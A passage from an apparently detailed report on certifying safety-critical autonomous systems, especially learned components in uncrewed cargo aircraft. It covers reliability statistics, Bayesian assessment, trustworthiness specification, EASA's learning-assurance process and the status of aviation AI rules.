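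Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that requirements of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour had prompted the work. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without failing. That observer should put the chance of another t failure-free hours at one half. The observer would need to have seen a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds on a billion more.

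Littlewood and Strigini thought a large fleet needs a limit this strict, even though no test programme can confirm that it has been met, because the fleet flies so many hours with so many critical systems on each aircraft. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development metrics because its writers had no confidence in the available methods. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the DO-178C passage and also cites IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard that recommends statistical testing but states that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

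In the best-known version of the argument, Kalra and Paddock's RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Demonstrating with 95 per cent confidence that autonomous vehicles match that rate would take 275 million miles without a death. At 30 miles an hour, the human rate is roughly three fatal events per ten million hours, some 300 times the aviation limit. The comparison is rough, since the driving figure covers every kind of fatal event and the aviation limit covers a single failure condition. Still, it suggests that a car company could one day collect enough miles while an aircraft manufacturer still could not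 collect enough hours. Most spacecraft have no fleet across which to accumulate hours.

### Attempts to shorten the wait

As engineers find and repair faults, each repair tends to improve reliability less, which limits what they can gain by extrapolating the improvement instead of waiting for proof. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini examined from a command and control system, the total testing time at the 40th failure was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. By the 130th failure, it was 70 times. Faults that show up often get repaired early, leaving those that rarely cause errors. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

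Butler and Finelli tried the extrapolation on a program from an earlier experiment. Between the first repair and the sixth, its chance of failing on each input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. If that trend continued, 23 repairs would make the program ultrareliable. But at ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Some systems can be tested faster than they run in real use. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing is enough for the same target. But a flight control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so tests that take a tenth of a second each run no faster than real flight.

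Parallel simulation weakens this objection. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven 20 million. Running in real time, 100,000 simulators would log 3 billion flight hours in under three and a half years. The value of those hours as evidence would depend on the simulation's accuracy. If the simulator drew wet tarmac incorrectly, the error would recur in every simulated wet landing, and a perfect record would not be evidence that the aircraft could land safely on real wet runways.

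Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate for neural networks based on sampling. First, an authority publicly fixes an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. Then a tester checks the network against that threshold without looking inside it:

1. The tester takes an input, such as a camera image, and makes many slightly altered copies.
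2. For each copy, the tester records the highest confidence that the network gave to any wrong answer.
3. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be mathematically transformed to do so, the tester uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would win.
4. The tester repeats this for other inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

The first stage is useful on its own because it separates the political decision about acceptable risk from the technical measurement and gives everyone the same standard for a retest. The measurement is quick because it uses near misses to estimate unseen failures. On 300-neuron networks for aircraft collision avoidance, it came within 1 per cent of an exact count in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

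That saving depends on the scores fitting a bell curve. They can fit well in the middle and badly at the extreme end, where one-in-a-billion failures lie, and a tester can't check the extreme end without an enormous sample. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always fit, for instance when random typing errors are added to a language model's input. Allowing for sampling error also becomes impractical at aviation levels. With the inequality they use, estimating an average to within one in a billion at 95 per cent confidence would take more than 10¹⁸ samples. The method looks useful for more modest targets, but even then, making small random changes to a picture of a dry runway doesn't test how a system handles snow.

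### What earlier evidence adds

Every authority knows something about a system's design and the people who built it before it sees test results. It may also have mathematical proofs about some parts of the system, or know that a simple monitor limits what the other parts can do. Bayes' theorem combines this prior evidence with the test results.

Suppose that before testing, an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a system fails once in a billion hours and gives the other 10 per cent to a rate of once in 10,000 hours. The system then runs for 10,000 hours without failing. A good system would almost certainly do that. A bad one would do it with probability exp(−1), or about 37 per cent. The assessor's belief in the good rate becomes:

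0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 0.96.

So 10,000 hours, a little over a year of continuous running for one machine, seem to give 96 per cent confidence in a one-in-a-billion failure rate. That confidence depends heavily on choosing a bad rate that the test could easily detect. The table changes only that rate.

| Failure rate if the system is bad | Belief in the good rate after 10,000 clean hours |
|---|---|
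| 1 per 1,000 hours | More than 99.99 per cent |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 96 per cent |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 91 per cent |
| 1 per million hours | 90.1 per cent |
| 1 per 100 million hours | 90.0 per cent |

A system that fails once in 100 million hours misses the target by a factor of ten, but it is almost as likely to survive the test as a system that meets the target. Almost all the confidence after the test was already there before it. An applicant can therefore make a short test look persuasive by assuming that a faulty system would fail much more often than this.

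*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a probability θ that the system meets an engineering goal ε, and a minimum failure rate that no system could beat because, for example, tyres burst. This avoids having to describe a full range of beliefs, which would usually involve guesswork. Infinitely many complete sets of beliefs fit those two statements, and the theorem identifies the one that gives the least support to the claim that the failure rate is at most p.

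If no failures have occurred, the least favourable beliefs put probability θ exactly on the goal and the rest just above p, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. For the very low failure rates of interest here, the number of clean miles or hours needed for a final confidence c then works out at about:

n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) ÷ ((1 − c)θ)] ÷ (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues applied the theorem to a car that is meant to be 100 times safer than human drivers and must be shown, with 95 per cent confidence, to be at least as safe as they are. The middle column below gives their results, and the right-hand column applies the same formula to an aircraft system with a limit of one failure per billion hours and a goal 100 times stricter.

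| Prior belief that the system meets its goal | Fatality-free miles for the car | Failure-free hours for the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Not used (RAND's method) | 275 million | 3 billion |
| 90 per cent | 69 million | 750 million |
| 10 per cent | 476 million | 5.2 billion |

Strong prior evidence cuts the requirement to a quarter. That helps a car company a great deal, but a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still need 250 years to meet it. Weak prior evidence makes the requirement longer than RAND's. The theorem also shows that no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor has stated no grounds for believing the vehicle is safer than that.

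The method is more practical for modest claims. Zhao and colleagues consider a robot that inspects offshore rigs, with a goal of one failure per 10,000 miles. An assessor who is already 90 per cent sure that the robot meets this goal needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles to claim at most one failure per 1,000 miles. The classical calculation requires about 3,000. A small drone flying over empty land might qualify for a similarly relaxed target.

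The argument then depends on where the 90 per cent comes from. If the assessor were already 95 per cent sure that the system met its goal, the formula would require no testing. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much belief a good record of past projects can justify. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90 per cent. But a success here means a product that was in fact ultrareliable, which the company could know only after an enormous number of hours in service. The new product must also resemble the old ones. Few makers of autonomous aircraft can have such a record.

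### Gaps in the record

These calculations assume that the assessor knows what happened in every hour of operation. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examined how less detailed records affect the assessment. Their example is a monitor in a driverless car that either allows the car's next move or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous move (a missed danger). Some records give only the total number of failures, without separating the two kinds.

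The missing detail makes no difference until a failure occurs, but then it can matter a great deal. Suppose the monitor misses a danger, and the assessor's only fixed belief about the best achievable performance is a minimum for both kinds of failure combined. This belief leaves open the possibility that a good monitor would produce only false alarms. In that worst case, a single missed danger proves that this monitor is not a good one. The assessor's guaranteed confidence therefore drops to zero, and no finite number of failure-free decisions can restore it.

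An assessor with grounds for setting a separate minimum for each kind of failure can regain confidence after a failure, but only slowly. In one of the paper's cases, the monitor fails after about 900 billion clean decisions, and the assessor needs some 10 trillion more to regain 95 per cent confidence. An assessor who knew only that something had failed would need about a thousandth as many. The assessor with less information is therefore more easily satisfied, even when using a method designed to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible mix of failures and using the worst result.

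It can also be hard to tell whether a failure happened. If the monitor brakes and nothing goes wrong, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise, and the answer depends on their model of the other traffic. The same problem arises whenever the cargo aeroplane's monitor abandons an approach, and a company that counted every abandoned approach as a success would hide its false alarms.

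Another assumption is that the result of one test doesn't affect the chances in the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, point out that failures often come in clusters, as when an aircraft flies into a long stretch of rough weather. Successes cluster for the same reason, so the 300 desert landings may amount to one long spell of easy conditions.

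If an assessor takes this possibility seriously but does not start with enough confidence in the system, failure-free operation raises that confidence at first and eventually lowers it. After a long enough run, even a good system with independent failures should have failed once or twice, so a record with no failures suggests that conditions have been unusually easy. Salako and Zhao conclude that such an assessor should not begin the test, since even a favourable result will eventually reduce confidence in the system. In practice, the cargo company would learn more from 300 landings spread over different airfields and seasons than from another 300 in the desert.

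### After a software change

Failure-free hours are direct evidence only about the software version that flew them. Littlewood and Strigini note that most models of debugging assume repairs work. But a repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much more dangerous that fault could be than the old one. The only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the new version for a long time without failure. On the strictest view, the count of failure-free hours restarts at zero after every update.

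Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, offer a less drastic approach. They treat the failure rates before and after the change as two unknown but related quantities, so evidence about how they are related allows some of the old record to count. A simpler calculation than theirs illustrates the idea. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent confident that the old version met its target and 95 per cent confident that the update did not make it worse. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 6 per cent, so the assessor can be at least 94 per cent confident that the new version meets the target. Another million failure-free hours on the old version might remove the 1 per cent doubt, but to reduce the 5 per cent doubt, engineers have to examine the change itself or test the new version.

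If a simple safety subsystem catches most of a learned component's mistakes, the failure rate of the whole machine may stay roughly constant when engineers retrain that component. Zhao and colleagues accept this only as a first approximation, because a retrained network makes different mistakes and the subsystem may catch a smaller share of them.

In their 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues studied 51 months of Waymo's data on disengagements, the occasions when control passes from the car to its human driver. They found that models of the trend in disengagements could help a company plan tests of frequently updated software, provided that it kept checking the forecasts against what happened. They warn against treating fewer disengagements as proof of safety. As the software improves, the human driver may come to trust it, pay less attention and fail to take over when necessary, which would also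 reduce the number of disengagements.

A new environment can invalidate an operating record as thoroughly as new software can. In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues use the same pair of linked failure rates for a vehicle that moves to another country with its software unchanged. Their method can count evidence from the old environment when there is good reason to think that the new conditions are less demanding. The cargo company wants to move to more demanding conditions, from a desert airfield in clear daylight to wet and snowy runways at night.

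## Trustworthiness as a property that must be specified for a context

Before anyone can test whether the cargo aeroplane is ready for snowy runways at night, someone has to write down what "ready" means. In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) point out that every technique for showing that an autonomous system is trustworthy needs a specification, whether the technique is testing, mathematical proof or monitoring in operation.

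Such a specification has to include assumptions that people normally leave unsaid. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. A program that generates designs from specifications would report that no robot can meet this requirement, because the specification doesn't rule out a wall that moves and hits the robot. The answer changes once engineers add that walls stay still. The cargo company might similarly forget to state its assumption that the runway lights work.

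The specification must also cover unwanted behaviour, which successful tests do little to rule out. *Managing Trustworthiness in Advanced Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends starting from the mission, stating the security properties that the whole system needs, and translating them into subsystem specifications that engineers can verify with conventional methods.

### Tate's three conditions

Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, offers a useful outline for a specification. A system is trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

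1. When people employ it correctly, it dependably does its intended job well.
2. When people employ it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
3. The people who are supposed to work with it dependably employ it correctly.

Without the third condition, a manufacturer could too easily satisfy the other two by writing instructions that nobody could follow and blaming every accident on misuse. Tate gives the example of a self-driving car that leaves its driver with nothing to do for hours and then needs the driver to act suddenly and decisively. People are very bad at monitoring a task that doesn't otherwise engage them, so such a car cannot be trustworthy.

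Software for reading medical images shows how easily testers can miss this problem. Some systems helped doctors identify cancers in controlled experiments, but in clinical practice they raised costs without improving detection, and some patients fared worse. One explanation Tate cites is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. A certification trial with hand-picked supervisors could mislead an authority in the same way.

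The third condition makes human behaviour part of a property of the system, but trustworthiness remains distinct from trust because the condition concerns what people do with the machine. Tate accepts that the performance of a human-machine team often depends directly on the operator's trust. An evaluator can still record whether supervisors engage the automatic landing and take over at the right times without asking about their attitudes. A supervisor who distrusts the camera satisfies the condition by following the procedure, but using the camera in fog violates it even if the supervisor trusts the camera.

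The distinction is still somewhat blurred, because on Tate's definition a supervisor who needlessly takes over landings makes the aeroplane less trustworthy. The specification can separate the causes by applying the first two conditions to the machine, and the third to the machine together with a stated group of users, their training and their displays. Even then, the machine may be what needs to change. Tate warns that its hardware and software affect how people work with it, and that later changes to training or displays generally cannot correct a poor design.

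The third condition matters even when nobody supervises the flight, because somebody still has to maintain the aeroplane and decide whether to send it out in bad weather. EASA (2026) has proposed a new issue of its AI guidance that explores operations where the human user is remote or absent.

### The attributes of trustworthiness

Tate's conditions are too general to test directly, so engineers break them down into attributes. Many of these come from dependable computing, whose researchers set up a joint committee on terminology in 1980. The definitions below come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), except for resilience, which uses the Trustworthy Software Foundation's definition as quoted in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023).

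| Attribute | Meaning | A question for the cargo aeroplane |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment | How often might it land beside the runway? |
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | How often does it lose sight of the runway during an approach? |
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | On how many days a year can it serve each airfield? |
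| Robustness | Dependability despite external faults | Can it land if some runway lights have failed? |
| Resilience | Quick and complete recovery from errors | How soon does it find the runway again after losing it? |
| Security | Confidentiality, integrity, and availability for authorised actions only | Could an outsider alter its software? |
| Maintainability | Ability to undergo repairs and modifications | Can a mechanic replace the camera without upsetting the landing system? |

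Avižienis and colleagues want a specification to state how frequent and severe failures may be, for named classes of fault and a given environment. Some attributes may be unnecessary. An aeroplane that carries gravel, for instance, may need little confidentiality. They also count it as a failure if a system meets a specification that describes the job inadequately.

Published lists of trustworthiness attributes vary widely. Chance and colleagues reviewed more than 60 papers and standards and sorted the qualities they found into eight categories: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, ethics and "regulatability" (how easily a regulator can verify and understand the system). Safety has no category of its own, and ease of maintenance comes under robustness. Putzer and Wozniak (2020), in *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*,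 let each project choose its own set of attributes. Allen and colleagues consider the concepts well defined in general, but say engineers must define and quantify them for each application.

This flexibility is sensible, but an applicant who left security off the list would never have to test for it. An authority should therefore agree the list before it discusses numbers. It should also expect the attributes to affect one another. Tate notes that engineers can treat a toaster's safety and performance mostly separately, but not a self-driving car's. If someone on the ground dazzles the cargo aeroplane's camera with a laser, the security problem is immediately a safety problem too.

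### Why a single score misleads

Attributes can also conflict, as Avižienis and colleagues point out for availability and safety. If engineers make the cargo aeroplane's monitor more sensitive, it will stop more dangerous landings but also more safe ones, and an island clinic will wait longer for its medicines. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a driverless car in a market square full of pedestrians. Waiting for a completely clear path is safest, but the car makes better progress if it creeps forward.

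A single score hides how the designers resolved such conflicts. Suppose an assessor marks two aeroplanes out of ten on each attribute, and the lowest acceptable mark is seven.

| Aeroplane | Safety | Availability | Security | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

Aeroplane B has the same average as A but is not safe enough. Chance and colleagues propose a chart that shows each quality against its own minimum, which would expose the problem. For the general public and non-specialist buyers, they also suggest a star rating that rises as more independent methods of assessment support the system. This could work as a label if a system below any minimum received no stars, but it would mainly measure the amount of evidence. Putzer and Wozniak use a one-dimensional "Trustworthiness Performance Level" for requirements during implementation, which is reasonable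 only if engineers have already settled the conflicts.

Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest deciding which requirements must always be met and which ones designers may trade against each other. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, similarly separates critical properties, which the system must never violate, from best-effort properties such as efficient use of resources. The cargo company's engineers could then maximise deliveries while keeping dangerous landings within a fixed limit. No one can guarantee that a system will never violate a critical property, because some faults are unavoidable and, as Avižienis and colleagues observe, no system is totally safe. In practice, a hard limit is therefore a maximum probability of harm that no gain in deliveries can justify exceeding.

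### The same detector in different conditions

The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system should work. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA reserves this term for the learned component and calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain. One example is Daedalean's camera-based landing aid for small aeroplanes. The conditions for the whole system include altitude, distance to the runway, time of day and weather, and EASA adds image brightness and contrast for the neural network. Engineers use these conditions to choose training images and decide what the system should monitor in flight.

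EASA suggests measuring how well the network detects runways by its recall and precision. Recall is the share of images containing a runway in which the detector finds it. Precision is the share of its detections that really are runways. Suppose a detector has 99 per cent recall and wrongly reports a runway in 1 per cent of images that contain none. On final approach, where perhaps half the images show a runway, its precision is 99 per cent. On a long flight over open country, where only one image in 1,000 shows a runway, its precision is:

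(0.001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09.

About ten of every eleven "runways" the detector reports would then be roads, canals or something else, even though the network is the same and the images are no harder to interpret. The detector might be good enough to confirm a runway at a known location, but using it to choose a place for an emergency landing would be dangerous.

The weather can change the result just as much. Suppose the network dangerously misplaces the runway on 1 approach in 10,000 in dry conditions and 1 in 50 in snow. If 1 per cent of a company's landings are in snow, the overall error rate is about 3 in 10,000. At a northern airfield where a third of landings are in snow, it is about 1 in 150. The network would meet a limit of 1 in 1,000 for the company as a whole but exceed it at that airfield.

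### One requirement written out

EASA notes that the reports on the Daedalean system did not set out complete requirements, which would be central to a real assessment. An example requirement for the cargo aeroplane is given below. Its numbers are invented, and a real project would derive them from its safety assessment.

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Domain | Paved runways at the forty listed airfields, in daylight, with visibility of at least 5 km and no snow or standing water; image brightness and contrast within the range of the training data |
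| Dangerous errors | On at most 1 approach in 1,000, the system marks its position as valid when it is wrong by more than 3 metres sideways |
| Usefulness | On at least 98 approaches in 100, the system gives a valid position throughout |
| Confidence | 95 per cent for each limit, shown separately for dry and damp runways |
| Response outside the domain | Within one second, the system marks its position as invalid and the aeroplane abandons the approach, then diverts to an airfield with another landing aid |

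Without the usefulness limit, a system that always marked its position as invalid would pass. The last row resembles the Daedalean design, which attaches a validity flag to every output. Its monitor can disable the output or signal that the aircraft should abandon the landing.

By the arithmetic for failure-free tests, the limit of one dangerous error in 1,000 approaches requires about 3,000 approaches without such an error on dry runways and another 3,000 on damp ones, spread over different airfields and seasons. Ten aeroplanes each making four approaches a day could finish in five months. But that error rate is far too high for the landing as a whole, so other defences would have to catch nearly all the dangerous errors. In its 2024 guidance, EASA said it would initially accept components trained on labelled examples only below the two highest assurance levels, A and B.

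The domain is probably the hardest element to get right. The aeroplane can work out whether it is daylight from its clock and position and can measure the brightness of an image, but it may depend on airfield staff to report standing water. If they don't, it may never begin its response for flying outside the domain. The list may also omit something that affects the network, such as fresh tyre marks. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) presents a method for specifying a learned component's domain. When its developers applied the method to a collision-avoidance system, they produced a more detailed domain than others defined for the same use. An authority should therefore ask how an applicant chose the listed conditions. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests also asking what the system should not be used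 for.

### Unpredictability and thresholds

Even a careful specification leaves the machine with uncertain decisions. During the ATTRACTOR project, Allen and colleagues identified four sources of unpredictability, adapted from the work of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann:

- **Missing detail.** Any description of the surroundings leaves things out, and some of them matter. A coarse map may not show a power line.
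- **Chance.** Nobody can say exactly when a gust will come or a bird will cross the flight path.
- **Ignorance of the past.** The machine doesn't know most of what has already happened. A months-old software error or a new crack in an engine housing can set off a chain of failures.
- **Approximation.** Models and computers have limited accuracy.

Finer maps, more inspections and better models help with most of these, but they cannot eliminate chance, so the machine needs a threshold at which it acts. In the earlier street-crossing example, the threshold was 80 per cent. At 79.9 per cent certainty that a person was in the street, the machine would not act, even though a person might still be there.

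The right action also depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose the cargo aeroplane's camera estimates a probability p that somebody is on the runway, and hitting a person is C times as bad as abandoning an approach. The aeroplane should abandon the approach when:

p × C > 1, or p > 1/C.

If C is a million, the threshold is one in a million, and the aeroplane would abandon the approach at both 79.9 and 80 per cent. A sharp boundary remains at one in a million, but it does little harm because landing and abandoning the approach have almost the same expected loss there. This fits the view of Allen and colleagues that engineers can treat every decision as an optimisation under uncertainty, with several objectives, and calculate how uncertain inputs affect the outcome.

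The formula works only if p is a true probability. When the camera reports a one-in-a-million chance that somebody is on the runway, somebody should be there in about one in a million such cases. A neural network's confidence score may not match the actual frequency, and checking it at such low values would take millions of examples.

Somebody must also choose C, and that choice is partly a moral judgement. Allen and colleagues say that users must set the thresholds and that subjectivity is inevitable. If the cargo company chose 10,000 instead of a million, its aeroplane would accept a hundred times the risk that somebody was on the runway. The company pays for abandoned approaches, while people on the ground bear much of the risk of landing, so the authority should not leave this choice to the company. It could publish one value for every applicant, which would still be subjective but would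 be open to challenge.

### Systems that go on learning after approval

A machine that learns in service may stop matching the version that engineers tested. Avižienis and colleagues count every modification during use as maintenance, and treat maintenance as a form of development. On that view, an aeroplane that modifies itself is still under development after the authority has finished checking it. They also define integrity as the absence of improper alterations, which is hard to apply to such a machine unless somebody has stated which alterations it may make.

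The simplest answer is to freeze the model. Sifakis treats self-adaptation as one of five aspects of autonomy, alongside perception, building a model of the surroundings, choosing goals and planning. This weakens the objection that freezing defeats the purpose of an adaptive system. An aeroplane that no longer learns can still notice a blocked runway and plan a diversion, although it cannot get better at either. That should be enough for most cargo flights.

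An airfield may repaint its markings or install new lights while the model stays the same. Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that a specification may stop matching the system's actual environment. EASA's paper for Asia-Pacific authorities tells them to ask how an operator will detect data drift and declining performance after deployment.

Engineers can instead allow adaptation within limits. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe systems that adapt only by switching among a few specified behaviours, or by building new behaviour from separately specified modules. The cargo aeroplane might learn a crosswind correction of up to two degrees for each airfield, but could not alter its runway detector. The authority would approve the whole permitted range in advance, and any alteration outside it would be improper. Approval becomes difficult as the range grows. Ten settings with five possible values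 each have nearly 10 million combinations, and modules that work well separately may interfere with one another. Limited adaptation also helps only with changes that somebody foresaw.

The remaining option is to approve each change, which can take years under present practice. Reviewers could work faster if they knew what a change affected, but Abeywickrama and colleagues list comparing successive specifications, and separating real differences from changes of wording, among the open research challenges. They call for standards that allow continuous certification while a system operates. Since certification is an authority's finding, the authority would still have to decide beforehand what evidence lets a change take effect. For example, it could agree that a retrained network may replace the old one after meeting the same written requirement on a new set of approaches. Engineers who kept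 retraining the network against the same test images could produce one that met the requirement only on those images, so the approaches would have to be new.

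## Evidence from design, proof and monitoring when a component has learned from data

New approaches can show how often a retrained runway detector makes mistakes, but only if the error rate is high enough for a test programme to measure. With conventional software, much of the confidence that authorities can't get from testing comes from how engineers wrote it. A component that has learned from data needs a different kind of design evidence, or an external safeguard that limits the harm it can do.

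### Why the chain from requirement to code breaks

Certification of conventional software depends on tracing code to requirements, which nobody can do for a network's weights. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from the joint committee drafting a standard for machine learning, describes a related problem. People design conventional software in a form that other people can understand and audit, but they cannot directly understand the complex design of a learned model. (EUROCAE is a European body that writes aviation equipment standards.)

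Engineers on the cargo aeroplane can still trace and check the code that runs the network, which mostly multiplies and adds numbers. But with different weights, the same code might do another task, such as recognising cats. An algorithm chose the weights that make it detect runways.

Testing the code more thoroughly doesn't help much. At the higher software levels, DO-178C calls for a check that the tests have exercised every part of the code, which can expose logic that isn't in the requirements. But processing a single photograph runs almost all of a typical network's code, so a team could pass this check without finding out how the network handles snow.

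The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* states that the current specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning. Manufacturers accept this difficulty because some jobs are hard to program by hand. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives as examples seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path.

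Aviation Today (2021) reported that EASA wanted to shift the assurance effort onto the data and the learning process, an approach it calls "learning assurance". The agency considered the main challenge to be guaranteeing that a model trained on a sample will perform adequately on data outside that sample.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw a development project as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side from tests of the parts to tests of the whole. EASA's process for learned components contains two Vs, which make a W. In the first, developers train a model and verify it on their own computers. In the second, they build and verify a version that runs on the aircraft's hardware.

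The first V begins with requirements for the learned component, including how it will detect inputs outside its domain. EASA allows this domain to be narrower than the whole system's if the network performs well in only some of the conditions, or occasionally wider if extra variety in the examples improves the network. The applicant also has to set requirements for the data, stating where they came from, how accurate they are, what rules the labellers follow and how the team prevents corruption.

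Next, the team collects and labels the data and divides them into three sets: a training set to fit the weights, a validation set to compare candidate models, and a test set for the final check. For safety-related uses, the test set must share no data points with the other two. The cargo company would do well to go further and keep all the data from each flight in a single set. Video frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are separate data points but almost identical, so assigning frames to sets at random would make the test too easy.

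The data must also cover the domain. As one check, EASA suggests splitting each parameter into ranges and counting the examples in every combination. Six parameters with ten ranges each give a million combinations, so even 20 images for each would require 20 million images. Some combinations will be physically impossible, and someone has to identify them. EASA accepts that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work.

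Before training starts, the team records its choice of model, learning method and performance targets. It must also confirm that the model will not keep learning in service, because EASA does not currently accept such systems. The team then trains the model, measures its performance on the validation set, and repeats with different settings until the results are good enough.

EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse the model could do in service than in training. A classic bound is:

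gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ n].

Here n is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The complexity of the model family, d, is the size of the largest set of examples that its models could fit under any labelling. With a complexity of 10,000, a million images and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the gap could be as large as 0.23, so a detector that erred on 1 per cent of its training images might err on 24 per cent in service. Reducing the gap to 0.001 would take more than 170 billion images. The formula also assumes that the training images are a fair sample of what the aeroplane will meet, so it gives no guarantee in snow if the sample contained none.

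EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose to be useful for neural networks. An applicant can instead derive a bound from the test set, which avoids the complexity term but needs a lot of test data. The applicant then again faces the problem of accumulating enough failure-free trials.

In the last step of the first V, the team verifies the trained model. It measures performance on the test set and checks each requirement. It tests stability by adding small disturbances, such as sensor noise, and robustness by trying fog, inputs from outside the domain and images designed to fool the network. If the model fails and the team tries to improve it, the test set may no longer be independent, and the team may have to collect a new one.

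The second V starts from a frozen model and an exact description of it. Engineers convert the model to a format that the aircraft's computer can run, and may simplify its arithmetic to save memory. Much of the remaining work is ordinary software development under DO-178C. However, Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025), in *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, found that a widely used machine-learning compiler transforms a network in so many ways that the result is difficult to trace. They wrote a simpler compiler for a particular accelerator chip, whose output engineers can inspect after each step. In 2024, EASA said that the hardware guidance needed for graphics processors, on which developers usually train networks, did not yet exist.

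Finally, the team verifies the model on the target hardware. Rounding makes its answers differ slightly from those of the original, and Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, calculate how much difference is tolerable. The calculation starts from a simple inequality:

error on the aircraft ≤ error of the trained model + difference between the two versions.

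One example is a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Its designers allowed a maximum error of 1.0 on the model's output scale. The trained model's largest error was 0.55, which left just under 0.45 for any error added by converting the model for deployment. Other measures of accuracy left less room, and the strictest allowed the converted model's output to differ from the original's by only 0.008. On an embedded processor with 32-bit arithmetic, the largest difference was less than a ten-thousandth of that limit. A version with 12-bit integers exceeded the limit, with a difference of about 0.02. These differences were measured on 4,288 test samples, so other inputs might produce larger ones.

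The second V can give an authority good evidence that the network on the aircraft behaves like the one the team tested. The first V can show that the team chose its data carefully and measured the network honestly, but it cannot give a reason for each weight. The rules so far therefore keep learned components out of the most critical functions.

### Where the rules stand

Neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have finished general rules for learned components. The W-shaped process comes from EASA's 2024 concept paper. That paper is preliminary guidance, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects.

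EASA began formal rulemaking on 10 November 2025 by publishing notice NPA 2025-07, which responds to the European Union's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the notice proposes general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA's website still listed the proposal as awaiting responses. A second notice is meant to apply the general standards to each part of aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that it would follow in 2026, but it had not appeared by September.

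The first notice would not cover an uncrewed cargo aeroplane with no real-time supervisor. EASA calls this kind of operation Level 3, or advanced automation, and explores it in the proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper, released on 3 June 2026. The draft also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA took comments on the draft until 12 August.

The joint industry standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, is also late. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The first issue will cover only models that learned from labelled examples before entering service, and only up to assurance level C, which is for software whose failure would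 have major but not hazardous or catastrophic consequences. The committee plans to address reinforcement learning in a second issue.

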